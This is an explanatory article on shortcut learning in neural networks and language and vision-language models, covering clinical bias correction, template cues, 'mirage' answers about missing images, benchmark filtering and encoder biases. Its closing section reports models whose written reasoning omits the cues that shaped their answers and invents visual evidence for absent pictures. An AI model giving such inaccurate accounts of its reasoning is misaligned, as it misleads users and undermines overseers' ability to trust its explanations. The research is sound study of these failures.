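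Penalising a network for relying on a cue does not force it to discard information about that cue. With some versions of the penalty, a simple detector could still identify the background almost perfectly from the network's features, although the network's answers no longer depended on the background. Methods that try to erase the information can also leave more of it behind than they seem to. After one such method was applied to an intermediate layer, simple linear detectors did little better than chance, but a more flexible detector still identified the background almost perfectly.

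Each of the 64 birds appears on both backgrounds, which gives variation that the training data lack. Labelling them as waterbirds or land birds would produce a small set in which the background does not predict the type of bird, and this set could be used to retrain the last layer. Reliance shaping does not need those labels, but it still needs pictures in which the cue varies independently of the animal.

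The same holds for a more realistic test on chest X-rays. The training set had 576 patients with a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and 576 with neither. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Several versions of reliance shaping matched or exceeded the balanced result, even when a language model picked out the suspicious features without being told which patients had drains. But the researchers estimated the directions from 600 further X-rays, chosen so that drains were equally common with and without a collapsed lung, which gave the procedure many exceptions that were absent from the classifier's training set.

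The X-ray test had only 25 patients in each group, so small differences between methods mean little. A worst-group accuracy of 56% is barely better than guessing between two answers. Even after the network stopped using the drain, it could not reliably recognise a collapsed lung in every group.

### Correcting a finished language model

A hospital that uses a ready-made language model may be unable to retrain it. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) propose a correction that works while the model answers, without anyone needing to know the cue. They asked Meta's language model LLaMA 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing only one word, which gave the patient's gender, changed the answer in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for high blood pressure.

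Their method uses the fact that one can apply the model's final output step to the features of any layer and see which answer that layer favours. The margin at layer $\ell$ is

$$m_\ell = z_\ell[\text{Yes}] - z_\ell[\text{No}],$$

where the two terms are the scores for "Yes" and "No". For each summary, the method compares the margin $m_e$ at an early layer, close to where the model first commits to an answer, with the margin at the last layer:

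- If both layers favour the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a threshold, the method pushes the output towards that answer.
- If both favour "Yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes towards "No".
- In all other cases, including those where the layers disagree, it leaves the answer alone.

The push raises or lowers the final margin by $2\alpha m_e$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and $m_e$ is the margin at the early layer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a downward push on a summary with a margin of 2.0 at the early layer and 1.8 at the end would give a final margin of $1.8 - 2.0 = -0.2$, changing the answer from "Yes" to "No".

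The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because the model had far more correct answers than errors, the net gain was 201 correct answers out of about 17,000 predictions, or a little over one percentage point of average accuracy. Simply instructing the model to rely on clinical findings caused a net loss of 126 correct answers. Applying the correction to every summary instead of selected cases raised the share of correct "Yes" answers that became wrong from 0.1% to 6.4%.

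Sakib and colleagues' method reduced the share of answers that changed with the patient's gender from 25.1% to 21.5% across the 16 diseases. For high blood pressure the share fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, but for two diseases it rose by more than three percentage points. The method corrected 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender was swapped and 4.9% of those that did not. The first kind might simply have been easier to correct, so the researchers also tried pushing every error towards the right answer by a fixed amount. This corrected 13.7% of the first kind and 14.8% of the second, which suggests that their method does act more on errors connected with gender.

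However, the effect is modest. After the correction, more than a fifth of the answers still depended on a word that should not matter. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only on questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

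## Do large pretrained models still make these errors?

Most of the networks described so far learned their task from one labelled dataset, or had only modest pretraining by current standards. Developers now often start with a much larger model that was trained on trillions of words or hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. They then fine-tune it on their own data or just ask it a question.

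Broader data should weaken many accidental pairings. Suppose a cue matches the label every time in one source and half the time everywhere else. If that source supplies a share $s$ of the training data, the cue matches the label in a share

$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)$$

of all the examples. This is 100% when the source is the only one, but 50.5% when it supplies 1% of the data. A hospital's metal token, or the crowd workers' habit of writing "sleeping" in contradictions, should lose most of its value in this way. Grass behind a cow should not, because people everywhere photograph cows in pastures. If the pairing holds 95% of the time in every source, it holds 95% of the time in the mixture, however many sources there are.

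Fine-tuning can also teach a pretrained model a new spurious correlation. A LessWrong post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes fine-tuning a large language model to tell code from prose when all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. When given Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted the passages by language. Sorting by language and sorting by code versus prose both fit the training data perfectly, so the data underspecified the task, and pretraining did not steer the model towards the intended rule.

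### Sentence templates in language models

A model can use the grammatical form of a question as a cue if questions about one subject tend to share a form. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call a frequent sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. A model they trained correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which follows the same template but means nothing.

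The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, so that they could control which templates went with which subjects. They used versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 21,606 fine-tuning examples came from Wikipedia facts that link two things, such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template.

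The researchers then tested whether the models could complete the facts when given either the template used for that kind of fact in training or one used for another kind. They also changed the words. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of correct completions, first with the usual template and then with another kind of fact's template. The examples show the template for countries, and the results are for the versions of OLMo-2 trained to follow instructions.

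| Wording | Example | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
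| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| New sentence structure | "a fundamental association exists between" | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

When the wording was kept from training, changing the template lowered the models' scores by 41 to 54 percentage points. The largest model had the largest drop, and versions without instruction training had similar drops. Larger models performed better on a new sentence structure, but much of that advantage disappeared when the sentence came from another kind of fact.

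The results with random words show that the question about Paris is not typical. Random words in the usual template produced the right completion at most 24% of the time, so the template alone was seldom enough. The models did almost as well with antonyms as with synonyms, but this is weaker evidence that form can override meaning than it appears, because the antonyms did not always reverse the meaning. For example, to "lack a superficial detachment" is, if anything, to be connected.

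A more basic problem with the experiment is that its sentences didn't specify which fact was wanted, because Shaib and colleagues kept them neutral to avoid revealing the subject area. When they put Catalonia into the template for what kind of thing something is, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "province" instead of "Spain". They scored this as a mistake, although the sentence didn't specify a country. The template was the best evidence the model had of what was wanted, and in training it had always gone with kinds of things. The experiment therefore shows how readily language models tie templates to subjects, but it is weaker evidence that they would ignore a clear request for something else.

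Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on FlanV2, a collection of many tasks written as instructions from a fixed set of templates. For each example, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar otherwise. Then they replaced words in the templates with synonyms and tested the model again. The scores below are from a task of classifying the sentiment of short messages.

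| Model | Familiar templates | Unfamiliar templates |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

Part of the gap comes from the way the researchers sorted the templates. A prompt with a few synonyms swapped in closely resembles the original, so a model that succeeded with the original will probably succeed again. Any model whose answers vary with the wording would show some gap, even if it had never associated a template with a subject.

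Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. All four models in the table are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

### Answers about missing pictures

The wording of a question can reveal the answer to a vision-language model, just as a hypothesis can in natural language inference. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories, and sent them to models without any image. One was "Identify the type of tissue in this histology slide". They call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing picture without any sign of doubt.

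Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* covers 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Newer versions sometimes had higher rates than the versions they replaced.

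The answers were often specific. GPT-5 identified the tissue on the missing slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd and read out a Texas licence plate. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, and diseases outnumbered normal findings in its answers. In this test, however, the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached. In the companies' ordinary chat interfaces, the models noticed the missing picture more often, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

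Like a deleted premise, a missing picture does not reveal how a model treats normal input. But the test does show how much of a benchmark's score a model can get from the text. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the pictures, and computed

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}}{\text{accuracy with pictures}}.$$

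The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

The ratio overstates how much the text reveals, because correct guesses raise it. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed at random without them would get a mirage score of about 71%.

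They also fine-tuned a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, ReXVQA, it did better than all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Guessing cannot explain this result, which shows, as a hypothesis-only classifier can, that the questions contain strong clues, but not that the other models used them.

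Models seem to have learned some quirks of particular benchmarks. When tested without the pictures, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate on two benchmarks if the prompt named the benchmark. This suggests a limit to the argument that broad data dilute the quirks of a single source, because a large model may be able to recognise the source and apply its quirks only there.

A common way to find questions that don't need a picture is to tell a model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when Asadi and colleagues didn't mention that the picture was missing. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They suspect that the model works differently when it proceeds as if a picture were present. They did not examine its internal calculations, and the instruction to guess also asked for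 a written reason, so the two prompts differed in more than one way.

### Filtering the questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, for comparing models on questions that require the picture:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without the pictures.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed ones, and remove whatever it can answer too.
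4. Test all the models on the remaining questions with the pictures.

They applied it, without the optional step, to three benchmarks. The last three columns give accuracy with the pictures, before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions | Left after filtering | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 1,730 | 428 (25%) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
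| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 2,000 | 514 (26%) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 | 240 (23%) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Luck accounts for a large part of what the filter removed, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of the questions can be answered without their pictures. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM offer five possible answers, so if three models guessed independently, at least one would answer a question correctly with probability $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$. The filter would therefore remove about half of the questions even if the text contained no clues. With the four options that Asadi and colleagues give for MMMU-Pro, it would remove 58%. The text does contain some clues, because each model answered between 32% and 50% of the questions correctly without pictures, well above the 20% or 25% expected from guessing.

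A model that gave the same answers with and without the pictures would score zero on the filtered questions, because the filter keeps only those it got wrong without the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, the models answered 67% to 73% of the filtered questions correctly with the pictures, which is good evidence that they used them. On MicroVQA, they did about as well as guessing. The remaining microscopy questions may also be harder for other reasons, as with the "hard" examples left after hypothesis-only filtering.

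Filtering changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks, each time by swapping second and third place. On MMMU-Pro, those two models were about five questions apart after filtering. Asadi and colleagues note that filtered scores are valid only for comparing models that took part in the filtering, because a new model might answer some of the remaining questions from the text alone.

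### Two possible mechanisms

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that mirages arise through two mechanisms. In the first, called textual bias, the model answers from the wording of the question without using any visual information. In the second, the model forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there, called a spurious image, and answers from that. If they are right, removing clues from the questions would not prevent every mirage.

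They looked for signs of this in answers given with the picture present:

1. Ask a model the same question with and without the picture.
2. Label the answer given with the picture "mirage-like" if both answers agree and use similar words. Label it "non-mirage-like" if the model objected to the missing picture.
3. Reword each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes one wording leads to a mirage-like answer and another does not, which gives a matched pair with the same picture.
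4. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of answer apart from the model's internal activations.

Their main results are for two openly available models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. On matched pairs from VQA-RAD, a linear probe of the activations passed between layers was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. Qwen's figure fell to about 57% on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Probes that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached at least 96% on VQA-RAD for both models.

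Ben-Levi and colleagues connect this pattern to the amount of text in the questions. VQA-RAD questions are short and contain little information, so a model that answers confidently without the scan may have to invent visual content. Longer questions contain more information the model can use. If this is right, rewriting questions could reduce textual bias but would not remove spurious images.

The evidence for two mechanisms is still indirect, and Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis. A model can give the same answer with and without the picture because the picture confirms what the text suggested, and in that case the label "mirage-like" is wrong. The researchers also found no signal in the part of the model that encodes the picture. The probes therefore show that the model's later processing differs between the two kinds of answer, but not that it contains a false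 picture. Changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes would be a better test.

Training can make mirages much rarer, whatever their cause. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method that first trains a model to distinguish the right picture for a question from wrong ones. Across ten base models, the rate of mirages on blank or unsuitable pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. No mirages remained on blank pictures, and most of the remaining failures involved a wrong picture of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The models also began to decline some questions whose pictures were suitable.

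### Cues in image encoders

Many vision-language systems rely on an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. CLIP, the best-known family of these encoders, learned from pictures and captions on the web. It was trained to produce similar numbers for a picture and its own caption, so nobody had to choose a list of labels.

In 2024, Wang, Lin and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a test for CLIP models. They sorted photographs of each animal by background and picked two backgrounds on which one CLIP model's accuracy differed sharply. Other CLIP models, with different designs and training data, also did worse on the harder background, which shows that models trained on web data share some background cues. Networks trained on ImageNet were less affected, but this doesn't show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than they do, because the researchers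 chose the backgrounds by CLIP's mistakes.

An encoder trained without captions can also pick up irrelevant cues. It learns which images resemble one another, and two X-rays may look alike because they came from the same machine. A classifier built on the encoder inherits these cues. Kauffmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that such cues are widespread in models trained without labels. In medical images and industrial inspection photographs, they led to large losses of accuracy when the mix of data changed. The researchers attribute the cues largely to the learning methods themselves. If they are right, better data alone might not remove the cues.

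More recent work confirms that openly available models still rely on background cues. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and CLIP. Such models may report an absent object because its usual background is present. One version of the paper's unlearning method cuts each training picture into an object and a background, then trains the model to keep answering "yes" when asked about the object alone and to stop answering "yes" when asked about the background alone. The paper reports fewer errors caused by backgrounds across these models. Like reliance shaping, the method needs pictures in which somebody has separated the cue from the object.

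### Finding cues that nobody suspected

A person has to suspect the background before testing for it. SPELUNKA, a method that Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, developed for image search, needs no such suspicion. It starts with a collection in which every picture fits the query, such as photographs of people for the query "person":

1. One model writes a caption for each picture.
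2. A language model extracts the things that the captions mention, such as "smiling" or "black shirt", and a program merges terms with the same meaning.
3. The encoder under test ranks the pictures by how well they match the query.
4. The method compares how often each thing occurs among the top-ranked pictures and in the whole collection.

If $p_{\text{top}}(e)$ and $p_{\text{all}}(e)$ are the shares of pictures that contain the thing $e$, the measure is

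$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

It should be close to zero for anything irrelevant to the query. Every photograph shows a person, so a smile should not raise a picture's rank.

The captions contain mistakes. Suppose the captioner mentions $e$ in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. Parent and colleagues show that the expected result is then

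$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}(e) = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e).$$

If the captioner mentions 60% of real smiles and invents one in 10% of the other pictures, a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 10. The direction is still right, provided that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. The proof assumes that the captioner makes the same kinds of mistakes at the top of the ranking as elsewhere. If broad smiles both raise a picture's rank and are easier to caption, the method will exaggerate the effect.

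The researchers tested three versions of CLIP and one version each of two other encoders, AIMv2 and SigLIP. On a collection of faces, the query "person" produced these differences, among others.

| Encoder | Feature | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2 | Asian woman | +18.7 points | +16.8 points |
| AIMv2 | Asian man | +16.9 points | +11.9 points |
| AIMv2 | Smiling | +12.3 points | +6.0 points |
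| SigLIP | Smiling woman | +7.7 points | +15.0 points |
| CLIP, largest version | Smiling | −8.7 points | +2.0 points |

Of the 15 differences that the researchers could compare between the two collections of faces, 14 had the same direction in both. The exception is in the last row. The agreement suggests that most of these associations come from the encoders rather than from one set of photographs.

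A shift in the ranking is a milder fault than a wrong label, because an encoder could rank smiling people first and still recognise everyone as a person. Such a shift matters most in image search, where users look only at the first results. The study dates from October 2026, but the encoders first appeared earlier, CLIP in 2021, SigLIP in 2023 and AIMv2 in 2024.

### Do a model's stated reasons reveal the cue?

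A language model's explanation of its answer can omit a cue that influenced the answer, so these methods are still useful. To test this, Turpin and colleagues in 2023 gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)", followed by a new question. The models shifted towards "(A)" and became less accurate. The models' written reasoning contained arguments about the question that supported the wrong answers, and did not mention the pattern.

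Reasoning models write much longer explanations before they answer, but they also leave out cues that influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Asadi and colleagues later tested newer models by asking them about pictures that were missing. They report that the models often did not mention the textual clues they may have used, and instead described a picture that would justify their answer. There was no picture, so the evidence they described was false even when the answer was correct. The paper does not report how often this happened. Because nobody had planted the textual clues, it is also less clear than in the earlier experiments which cue the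 models used.

The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on questions about X-rays also wrote explanations. Some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own, although the model could not process images. A reader who judged the explanations by how well they fit the question could not tell that the model had no access to the X-rays.

A developer can still use an explanation that mentions a cue to decide what to test, but should not rely on the cue's absence, which is only weak evidence that the model ignored it. Checking that requires changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. None of the experiments with planted cues or missing pictures included the strongest models of late 2026. The newest closed models in the study by Asadi and colleagues are from the end of 2025, and it is unknown whether their successors describe missing pictures less often or disclose more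 of the cues they use.
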